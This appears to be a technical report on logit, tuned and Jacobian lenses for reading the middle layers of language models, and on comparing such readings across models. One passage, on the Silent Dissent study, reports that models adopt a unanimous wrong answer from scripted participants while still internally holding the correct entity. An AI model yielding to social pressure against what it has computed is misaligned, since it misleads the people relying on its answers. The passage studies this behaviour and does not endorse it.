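# Using the logit lens across language models through translated representations

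## How the logit lens reads a middle layer

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, often dozens, and predicts the next word only at the end. The logit lens takes the numbers the model holds after an earlier layer, feeds them straight into the model's output step, and lists the words that score highest. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. It is now a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

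A logit lens is specific to one model. Using it across models would also require a fitted map from one model's intermediate vectors into another's coordinates. A researcher could then read both models through one lens and compare their layers on one scale. Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure separately, but the combination is still largely a proposal. How far it could work depends first on what the lens can show within a single model.

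### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 and most later language models are decoder-only transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. For each input token, the model looks up a vector in its embedding matrix. The largest GPT-2 has a width of 1,600, meaning that each vector contains 1,600 numbers. Its 48 layers then modify the vector one after another.

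Each layer has two parts. An attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (MLP) then processes each position separately. The model adds the output of each part to the vector that came in, so nothing is simply replaced. With the normalization steps inside the layer left out, the formula in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models answer yes/no questions about causes, is

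$$u_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = u_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u_\ell).$$

Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The vector $h_\ell$, called the hidden state, is the value of that sum after layer $\ell$ at one token position.

After the last layer, $L$, come three more operations. A final normalization brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, then turns the vector into scores: the score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector. Last, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum, which gives a probability for every token:

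$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big).$$

Suppose a toy model has width 2 and a vocabulary of two tokens, where the row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "London" is (0, 1). If the normalized final state is (3, 1), the logits are 3 and 1, and the softmax gives "Paris" about 88% and "London" about 12%.

### Leaving out the later layers

Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final state equals any earlier state plus everything that the later layers contribute. Writing $F_k$ for the whole contribution of layer $k$,

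$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from this identity by setting the sum to zero. What remains is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each layer and position. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the residual stream. Some accounts, such as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), omit the normalization from the formula, but a real model's output step includes it. The method needs no training and no data beyond the text being studied. Researchers usually show the results as a grid of layers against positions, where each cell contains the top token and is coloured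 by that token's probability or rank.

The grid isn't guaranteed to make sense. Nostalgebraist imagines a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. The rotations would preserve all the information, but the lens would return nonsense because the middle states would no longer line up with the rows of the unembedding matrix. The post gives two reasons why real transformers tend not to do this. Each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same coordinates is the easiest thing to learn. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few large ones.

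Belrose and colleagues found some support for this picture in Pythia-6.9B, one of the open models EleutherAI trained for research. Deleting any single layer except the first barely raised the model's loss. The layers' contributions also pointed in a loss-reducing direction at least 95% of the time, though only slightly, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. However, the lens drops every later layer at once, which is a much larger change than deleting one layer.

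### First findings on GPT-2

Nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and read the state after each layer. The next-token distributions moved roughly step by step towards the final one and often came close to it well before the last layer. The earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. The middle layers gave better guesses, and the last layers mostly reordered the top candidates.

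Many of the wrong guesses were reasonable. After "GPT-3, an", the middle layers predicted "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", they predicted a continuation that would have made "autoreceptor", but the model's final prediction made "autoregressive". After "model with 175", they predicted "million" and the final layer predicted a comma, but the text continued with "billion". As this last case shows, the readings converge on the model's own output, which may be incorrect.

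The more surprising result was how abruptly the readings moved away from the input token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a reading taken before the first layer returns more or less the input token itself. The readings jumped away from that token right after the first layer, rather than gradually as the prediction formed, and it was seldom near the top in later layers. Nostalgebraist measured the jump with the KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution departs from another, but corrected the post after commenters pointed out that this measure is not symmetric and does not behave like a distance. Measured from the input's side, the jump is much smaller, and the input token often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000.

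One test in the post shows that the lens can miss information the model uses. One sentence in the prompt said that people who use the word "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter. A second sentence began with nearly the same phrasing and stopped just before the word, which GPT-2 correctly predicted. At that position, "plasma" ranked far down until the last few layers, although the model must have kept it somewhere in a form precise enough to copy. At the word's first occurrence, the input token kept a very high rank through the layers, and nostalgebraist guesses that early layers preserve rare words for later use. For this reason, nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

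### Where the readings fail

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on several other models. When nostalgebraist tried it in 2021 on GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, it extracted little of use. A variant that keeps the model's last layer in place helped only in part, and Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also report poor results for BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top guess was often the input token rather than a plausible next token, which could mislead a reader into thinking the model expected the input token to repeat.

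Even where the readings look sensible, they are biased towards some tokens and against others. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large body of text, once at a middle layer and once at the output. With an unbiased lens, each token's two averages would match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B. Belrose and colleagues add that the readings from successive layers therefore can't be treated as a belief that changes with the evidence, because anyone who knows the bias can predict the direction of the next change.

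The bias is easiest to see with common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) grouped tokens by frequency in Wikipedia and recorded which group the top guess came from at each layer. Under the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers. They think this is probably just because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a failed reading will usually land in it. A tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer, gave the opposite result on the same model and texts. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of its top guesses came from the ten most frequent tokens.

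Both failures have plausible causes in the derivation. The later layers may add something far from zero on average, in which case the lens leaves out a constant offset that the output step relies on. The layers may also represent the same information along different directions, so the rows of $W_U$ pick up the wrong part of an early state. In practice, the early layers are the main problem. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, confines its lens analysis to the last ten layers, where the tokens are legible.

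### Models that share one matrix for input and output

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. Research suggests that tying does not help the lens, even though the first vectors of a tied model already lie in the coordinates of the output. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of the open model OLMo-1B. They fitted a linear map between the matrices and measured how well the vectors for each token matched. The tied matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix (average cosine similarity 0.719) more than its input matrix (0.525).

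The cause appears to lie early in training. In the first thousand steps of a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the learning signal reaching the shared matrix came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's signal by five moved the matrix in the expected direction, but only slightly, lowering its similarity to the untied output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369.

The first layers of a tied model therefore start from vectors that training has shaped mainly for a different job, and their states are harder to read. Even after a tuned-lens correction, the reading at the input of the tied OLMo was about 9.2 bits from the final output, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied version. The gap narrowed in later layers. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may make up for the early mismatch. They had only one training run per setting, and the two OLMo versions used different editions of the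 training data. Still, anyone comparing the early layers of a tied and an untied model should expect tying alone to make some difference in readability.

### Readable does not mean used

When a token ranks high in a lens reading, the hidden state contains information that the output step can decode into that token. The reading does not show whether later layers use this information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

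Researchers can find out what a model uses only by changing or removing part of a hidden state and seeing whether the output changes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) does this with small looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly. The models had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next, and the researchers used the logit lens to find the current entity in the hidden state. After extra passes through the layers, the lens still identified the entity in 96.9% of cases, but the model could hardly take the next step from that state. Its score for the following entity was 0.038, compared with 0.650 from a freshly computed state. Adding a single direction to the old state brought the score back up to 0.698. So the lens can find the right content in a state that the next layers can barely use.

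Studies that read states with probes, small classifiers trained for the purpose, have found similar gaps. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), three properties of a bracket sequence were decodable, including its nesting depth and the bracket at the top of the stack. Only the top bracket mattered for the task, and removing the directions for the other two properties had almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. Some final-layer states contained the count without affecting the answer, and some middle-layer states changed the answer although a probe could recover little of the count from them. These models are small or specialised, and the size of the gap could differ in a large language model, but the results show that a model doesn't necessarily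 use the information that can be read from its states.

A token's absence from a reading is also weak evidence that the state lacks the related information, since the reading depends on the matrix as much as on the state. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took the final hidden state of Pythia-1B at an early point in its training, on the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The unembedding matrix from that point scored the ungrammatical "is" above "are", but the matrix from the end of training, applied to the same state, scored "are" higher. The state therefore contained information about the plural subject before the model's own output step could express it.

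### Why another model's matrix does not fit

He and colleagues could swap matrices because both came from the same training run, with the same width and vocabulary. A researcher who wants to read a hidden state of model A with the unembedding matrix of a separately trained model B can't rely on these shared properties.

Often the multiplication is not defined. Each row of B's matrix has as many numbers as B is wide, and widths vary within a single family: 1,024 in Pythia-410M, 2,048 in Pythia-1B and 2,560 in Pythia-2.8B. A state from Pythia-1B therefore has no dot product with a row of Pythia-410M's matrix, because their lengths differ.

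Even if two models had the same width, the lens could misread one model's states using the other's rows, because each training run produces its own coordinates. In the toy model from earlier, "Paris" had the row (1, 0), "London" had (0, 1), and the state (3, 1) gave "Paris" the higher logit. If everything in that model is rotated by 90 degrees, the rows become (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the state becomes (−1, 3). The logits are still 3 and 1, so the two models behave identically. But the rotated state, read with the original rows, scores −1 for "Paris" and 3 for "London", and the lens would report "London" with 98% confidence.

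The matrices that Lopardo and colleagues compared show the same problem in real models. Vectors for the same token in the output matrix of the untied OLMo-1B and the shared matrix of the tied version had an average cosine similarity of 0.014, almost zero. The best-fitting rotation raised it to 0.669. For Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, the same step raised it from 0.001 to 0.507. These figures are for token vectors, not hidden states, but a model scores its last hidden state against such vectors. The models in each pair therefore share much of their structure, but their different coordinates hide it. The similarity stays below 1 after rotation, which suggests that a rotation does not account for the whole difference, even between closely related models.

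Vocabularies differ too. GPT-2 and Pythia have about 50,000 tokens and BLOOM has more than 250,000, so a word that is one token in one model may be two or three in another. B's matrix can only return B's tokens, so comparing the result with A's own output requires some way to match the two vocabularies.

A map from A's hidden states to B's could handle the differences in width and coordinates together, but matching tokens is a separate task. Coordinates can also differ between a middle layer and the last layer of a single model, and corrections to the logit lens address that simpler case.

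## Lenses that correct for differences between layers

The logit lens applies the same output step at every layer, which assumes that all layers store information in the same coordinates as the last one. Two later methods drop that assumption by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix specific to its layer before applying the model's own output step. The tuned lens learns this matrix from the model's final predictions, and the Jacobian lens computes it from the model's derivatives.

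The toy model with "Paris" and "London" shows what such a matrix can do. Suppose a middle layer holds the rotated state (−1, 3), and the later layers turn it by 90 degrees into (3, 1). Leaving normalization aside, the logit lens again favours "London" at the middle layer, although the model goes on to predict "Paris". Multiplying the state by

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

gives (3, 1), and the reading then agrees with the output. Real layers do much more than rotate, so one matrix can only approximate them. The two lenses choose different approximations.

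### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found signs that the coordinates of hidden states change between layers in Pythia-12B. They compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states at different layers, which record how the coordinates vary together. The matrices were less similar when the layers were farther apart, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it. Two coordinates with extreme variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them.

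Their tuned lens adds a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

The vector represents the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix accounts for a change of coordinates between layers. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a "translator", but this report uses "lens correction" to avoid confusion with a map between two models.

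To train the correction, they run text through the frozen model and record its final distribution $p_L$ at each position. They then adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between that distribution and the reading:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell^{\text{tuned}})\big].$$

The correction is trained to match the model's own prediction, including its mistakes. This avoids rewarding it for learning facts about text that the model itself has not learned, which could happen if it were trained on the true next token.

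Training starts from the identity matrix and takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues could train the corrections for all layers of a model in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. Keeping the unembedding matrix fixed helps because the correction matrices are much smaller. In Pythia-1B, a correction matrix has about 4 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have about 100 million. When the researchers trained new unembedding matrices, these needed more steps and often gave worse predictions.

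The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. It was also much less biased towards particular tokens, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave plausible predictions in the layers where the logit lens had failed. A correction for one layer usually carried over to nearby layers with only a modest loss. This loss was smaller when the two layers' covariances were more alike (rank correlation −0.78), so the corrections seem to respond to gradual changes in the states.

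Another test used the lens to measure how hard a question is for the model. Belrose and colleagues counted the layers Pythia-12B needed before its top answer stopped changing, and compared this depth with the point in training at which the model had settled on its answer. If harder questions need both more layers and more training, the two numbers should rise together. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks, including QNLI, where the correlation was 0.409 with the tuned lens and −0.099 with the logit lens. The logit lens gave the stronger correlation on the other three, so better prediction of the output did not improve every use of the readings.

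### Testing the tuned lens by intervention

A trained map might use patterns in the hidden state that the model does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions on which the tuned lens depends most. They replaced a state's component along a direction with its average value and measured how much the lens's distribution changed. After finding the most influential direction, they looked for the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers.

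At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens closely tracked its influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. None of the directions tested had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

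In a second test, on Pythia-160M, they replaced the content of the ten most influential directions with content from another text and checked whether the lens reading and the model's output changed in the same way. Agreement increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on irrelevant patterns, but they can't establish that a token in the reading was already present at that layer. Suppose a state contains "France", and later layers use it to compute "Paris". A tuned lens could learn to turn the direction for "France" into a high score for "Paris". Removing the "France" direction would then lower the score for "Paris" in both the lens and the model, even though "Paris" had not yet been computed at that layer.

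### Moving a correction to a fine-tuned model

Belrose and colleagues also tried a simple form of cross-model reading. They trained lens corrections on LLaMA-13B and copied them to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They computed the scores with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. For comparison, they trained a second set of corrections on Vicuna itself.

On RedPajama, an open copy of LLaMA's training data, the borrowed corrections raised the divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. On a set of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, the two sets of corrections did not differ significantly. The borrowed set clearly outperformed the plain logit lens.

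In this experiment, Vicuna's states enter LLaMA's corrections unchanged, so the translator between the models is the identity matrix. This is possible because Vicuna began with LLaMA's weights and therefore with its coordinates. The result does not extend to separately trained models, which do not share starting weights.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is based on the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives describing how a small change to a hidden state would affect the final state. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final state changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier state.

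A hidden state influences the output at its own position and, through attention, at later positions. The size and direction of this influence depend on the text. The J-lens averages over many texts $x$, source positions $t$ and target positions $t'$:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The reading then puts $J_\ell$ in the place of all the later layers:

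$$p_\ell^{J}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that fitting the lens takes one forward pass per text and one backward pass for each dimension of the state. For a model of width 2,560, that means 2,560 backward passes per text, though software can run them in batches. The fitting happens once per model, and each later reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made lenses for several open models in a collection called *Jacobian Lens*.

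The same matrix also gives a direction for each token. Before normalization, the score of token $w$ is the dot product of its row $u_w$ in the unembedding matrix with $J_\ell h_\ell$. Moving the matrix to the other side gives

$$u_w^\top J_\ell h_\ell=(J_\ell^\top u_w)^\top h_\ell,\qquad v_{\ell,w}=J_\ell^\top u_w.$$

The J-lens vector for $w$, written $v_{\ell,w}$, is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most raises the token's score, to first order and on average. With the toy matrix $M$, the vector for "Paris" is (0, 1) and the one for "London" is (−1, 0). Their dot products with the middle state (−1, 3) are again 3 and 1.

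In real models, J-lens vectors can point in very different directions from the matching rows of the unembedding matrix. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the two for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 34 layers. The average cosine similarity was 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, and reached 0.79 only at layer 33. Researchers can also compare J-lens vectors between models, because each vector belongs to a named token.

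### Different definitions of the average

Papers differ in which positions they include in the average. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use the current position and all later ones, as does *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models represent danger. Petrowitsch and colleagues follow the original code, which sums over the target positions and averages over the source positions. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, because they attract an unusually large amount of attention and have atypical statistics. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, include only the positions after the current one.

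If all texts have the same length, summing over all pairs of positions and averaging over them equally give results that differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalization removes. An average that first gives every source position the same total weight produces a different result, because early positions have more positions after them and so count for more in the sum.

Leaving out the current position matters more near the output. After the last layer, a state can't influence any other position, so an average that starts at the next token is zero there. An average that includes the current position is a multiple of the identity at that point and reproduces the model's output.

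The later positions also seem to account for much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, reports that Gurnee and colleagues tested versions with the derivatives restricted to a single target token. These versions scored only slightly better than the logit lens, although the review adds that Gurnee and colleagues still found them better by eye in some earlier layers.

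Yan and colleagues found that a small share of the pairs of positions accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or to a near neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others in the text. Using only the 10 to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives made the lens better at finding correct intermediate concepts.

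The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, also weights positions unequally. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each and combines the averages using weights fitted on questions with a known intermediate step. It also computes the derivatives differently, so that less noise builds up. The result is still one matrix per layer, but it now depends on labelled tasks as well as ordinary text.

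### Average slope and best-fitting line

An average derivative can differ from the slope of a best-fitting line, though the two are easily confused. The average derivative describes the effect of small changes around each point, while the slope describes how the outputs vary from one point to another. For example, if $f(h)=h^3$ and $h$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the derivatives are 3, 0 and 3, which average 2, but the line that fits the three outputs has a slope of 1.

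The two slopes agree when the inputs follow a normal distribution. In that case, as Yan and colleagues show,

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

where the right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction by least squares. They treat the J-lens as an approximation to this prediction. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the error from curvature and the error from non-normal inputs both shrank towards the last layer. This could help explain why the lens works poorly in early layers.

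Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few enormous values. They also point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any single one of them. In their account, the J-lens favours directions whose effects are large and similar across token positions and contexts. If a change has strong but opposite effects in two contexts, those effects can cancel out in the average.

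Findings on Gemma-3-4B-it are consistent with this. Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 on. Words in antonym and translation tasks ranked only about 200th at their own tokens at layer 4, and words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. They suspect that averaging over contexts keeps the effects a word has consistently, which would favour names over a word such as "flat", which has 24 senses. A token may therefore be missing from the lens's output because of the averaging rather than because the state lacks it.

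### Finding intermediate steps

The J-lens is most useful when a model works something out that it doesn't say. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne has to identify France before it can answer "Paris". According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Gurnee and colleagues could change the answer by replacing the intermediate country's J-lens direction with another country's. In the middle layers, this worked better than replacing the answer's direction. The reviewer regards this as evidence against a simpler explanation that the model only adds a general idea of Frenchness to the idea of a capital city.

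The review also highlights multi-step arithmetic problems, where changes to successive intermediate results worked in successive bands of layers. The reviewer's team reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but in some of the team's prompts, replacing the answer worked about as well as replacing the intermediate step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the useful range of layers at roughly 38 to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the readings converge on the output.

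Zahedi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". For each lens, they found the first layer at which the correct state appeared in the top five at the city's token. Over the 25 US questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly, the median was layer 7 for the J-lens and layer 22 for the logit lens. They then removed the hidden state's component along the J-lens vector for one state, such as Texas, and added a component along the vector for another. At layer 21, this edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same edit with rows of the unembedding matrix worked in 38%, and edits along random directions never worked.

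"Texas" was also readable at the last token of the question, but replacing it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of the pairs. Even a better lens can therefore still show information at a position where the model makes little use of it.

The J-lens vector worked well for changing a fact that later computation would use. To force a particular next word, Zahedi and colleagues had more success in earlier layers by pushing the last token's state along that word's row in the unembedding matrix. This worked for at least 90% of the items starting at layers 6 to 8, depending on the task, while the J-lens vector became equally effective only at layers 22 to 30.

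In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) compared the two lenses on four open models. Each model completed statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", and scripted participants then unanimously gave a wrong answer. When a model adopted this answer, they checked whether the unstated country, city or university from its original reasoning was still among the top 100 tokens. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity, so 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum.

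| Model | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Ni and Zou fixed the layers before running these tests, but for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama they had chosen layers where the J-lens did better on separate development questions. When they compared ranks without the cut-off, the J-lens's advantage disappeared for Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed for Gemma. The J-lens often moved the right entity into the top 100, but the logit lens sometimes detected it too.

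### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 found no general advantage for the J-lens over the logit lens. The first test used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. In early layers of the small model, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

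The second test covered the next five positions, where averaging over future effects should help. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was about 8 to 9 nats (a unit of log-probability) worse at every distance. In GPT-2 medium, the gap widened from about 5 nats at the first position to more than 7 at the fifth.

The replication fitted its first lens on only 30 texts, but increasing the number to 150 barely changed the result. Leaving the first 16 positions out of the fit helped much more, lowering the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 lowered it to 408. The logit lens still performed far better. A version that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries appeared to perform best at seven layers, but it mostly returned commas, spaces and other common tokens, which can score well on a rank test without carrying any information about the state.

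A programming error is an unlikely cause. The replicated code reproduced the logit lens exactly when its matrix was the identity, and its derivatives matched a numerical check. However, the first test is a poor measure of the J-lens, since *Silent Alarm* cautions that the lens's distribution should not be read as a next-token prediction. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The result for future tokens is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages over them.

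The replication did not test unstated intermediate steps, so it doesn't contradict the findings on Gemma and Qwen. It is evidence against the J-lens being better than the logit lens for every model and purpose. The models were small, with at most 355 million parameters, and came in only two sizes, too few to show how the gap changes with scale.

### Refitting the J-lens after fine-tuning

A J-lens may not transfer to a fine-tuned model as easily as LLaMA's corrections transferred to Vicuna. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, notes that the average Jacobian is specific to one checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Fine-tuning changes the later layers and can therefore change the derivatives, even if the hidden states keep similar coordinates.

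The published lens for Gemma-4-E4B-it came from the base model, so Ni and Zou fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned version with 100 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The score for the original intermediate entity was 0.237 with the new lens and 0.105 with the base model's lens. The 95% intervals, 0.175 to 0.299 and 0.065 to 0.150, do not overlap.

The borrowed lens still found a signal, but it was less than half as large. Part of the gap could come from other differences between the fits, such as their training text. But in Qwen3.5-4B, fitting on dialogue, mixed text or WikiText changed the readings by about 0.02 or less. Refitting Llama's lens also changed its main score little, from 0.034 to 0.024. The mismatch between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma is therefore a plausible cause, though Ni and Zou did not isolate its effect.

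This result does not prove that a tuned lens transfers better than a J-lens, because the two studies used different models and measures. Belrose and colleagues measured agreement with the final output, while Ni and Zou measured the rank of an unstated entity. Still, a researcher borrowing a J-lens from a related model should first check it against one fitted on the target model.

### Predicting the output or reading the state

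The two corrected lenses can disagree even when both work as intended, because they approximate different things. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output and can use any linear pattern that helps it do so. It can therefore favour an answer that usually follows from the content of a state before the model has computed that answer. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues observed this on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, where the tuned lens tended to skip those steps and show the answer.

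The J-lens uses the average effect of a very small change to a hidden state. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* illustrates how this differs from linear regression between hidden states with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the name, the model may already retrieve "basketball" for later use, even though the word is unlikely to come next. The J-lens can find it because a stronger "basketball" component would make the word more likely further on. A regression fitted to predict the final state would also pick up associations that the later layers normally add. The tuned lens minimizes the KL divergence between token distributions, so it is not exactly such a regression, but it also learns from correlations with the output.

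The J-lens describes a state through single tokens, so it can miss a concept that has no token of its own. The reviewer also expects noise and false positives because the average it uses is so crude. The tuned lens is a more direct way to measure how close a layer is to the model's final prediction, because it was trained to match that prediction. The J-lens has stronger support for identifying an unstated intermediate step, especially where an edit along the same direction changes the answer.

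## Comparing models through their own lenses

An own-lens reading is the token distribution that a model's own lens gives for one of its hidden states. Researchers can compare these readings between two separately trained models, even though they can't compare the hidden states number by number. "Paris" names the same city in both readings, even if the models represent it along different directions. Comparing own-lens readings is the simplest way to compare the layers of different models because it requires no translator.

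### Putting two readings on one scale

Both models process the same prompts. Their tokenizers may split the text differently, so it is safest to compare the models at the end of the prompt, where both have read the same words. At each layer, the lens gives a distribution $p_A$ over model A's vocabulary and a distribution $p_B$ over model B's.

Because the vocabularies differ, the comparison keeps only a set $S$ of words that are single tokens in both. Dividing by the set's total probability makes the remaining values add up to 1:

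$$q_A(w)=\frac{p_A(w)}{\sum_{v\in S}p_A(v)},\qquad q_B(w)=\frac{p_B(w)}{\sum_{v\in S}p_B(v)}.$$

Rescaling the probabilities over the shared words $S$ can hide a large difference between the models. Suppose $S$ contains only "Paris" and "London". A gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and B gives them 0.006 and 0.002. After rescaling, both readings are 75% "Paris" and 25% "London", although B's lens put more than 99% of its probability on other tokens. Any comparison that rescales should therefore also report the total probability of the shared words before rescaling.

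The models may also have different numbers of layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), which tracks where in a model the top prediction stops changing, numbers the layers from 0 and divides each layer's number by the last layer's number. On this scale of relative depth, layer 24 of a 32-layer model corresponds roughly to layer 61 of an 80-layer model.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the two rescaled distributions are. It compares each of them with their average, $m$:

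$$\mathrm{JS}(q_A,q_B)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_A\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_B\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(q_A+q_B).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no words in common. If one model gives "Paris" 88% and "London" 12%, and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is about 0.47 bits.

The plain KL divergence has no upper limit and becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to a word that has a nonzero probability in the other. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared readings of the same word in different contexts and got some non-finite values in the last layers of Llama-3.2-3B, so it used ranks. *Dancing Tokens* keeps only the top 256 tokens at each layer and replaces missing probabilities with one billionth,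 but the result then depends partly on that choice. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is zero only where both are zero.

A simpler measure is rank overlap, such as the fraction of their top ten words that the two readings share. It doesn't depend on the words' exact probabilities, which helps when one lens produces much sharper distributions than the other.

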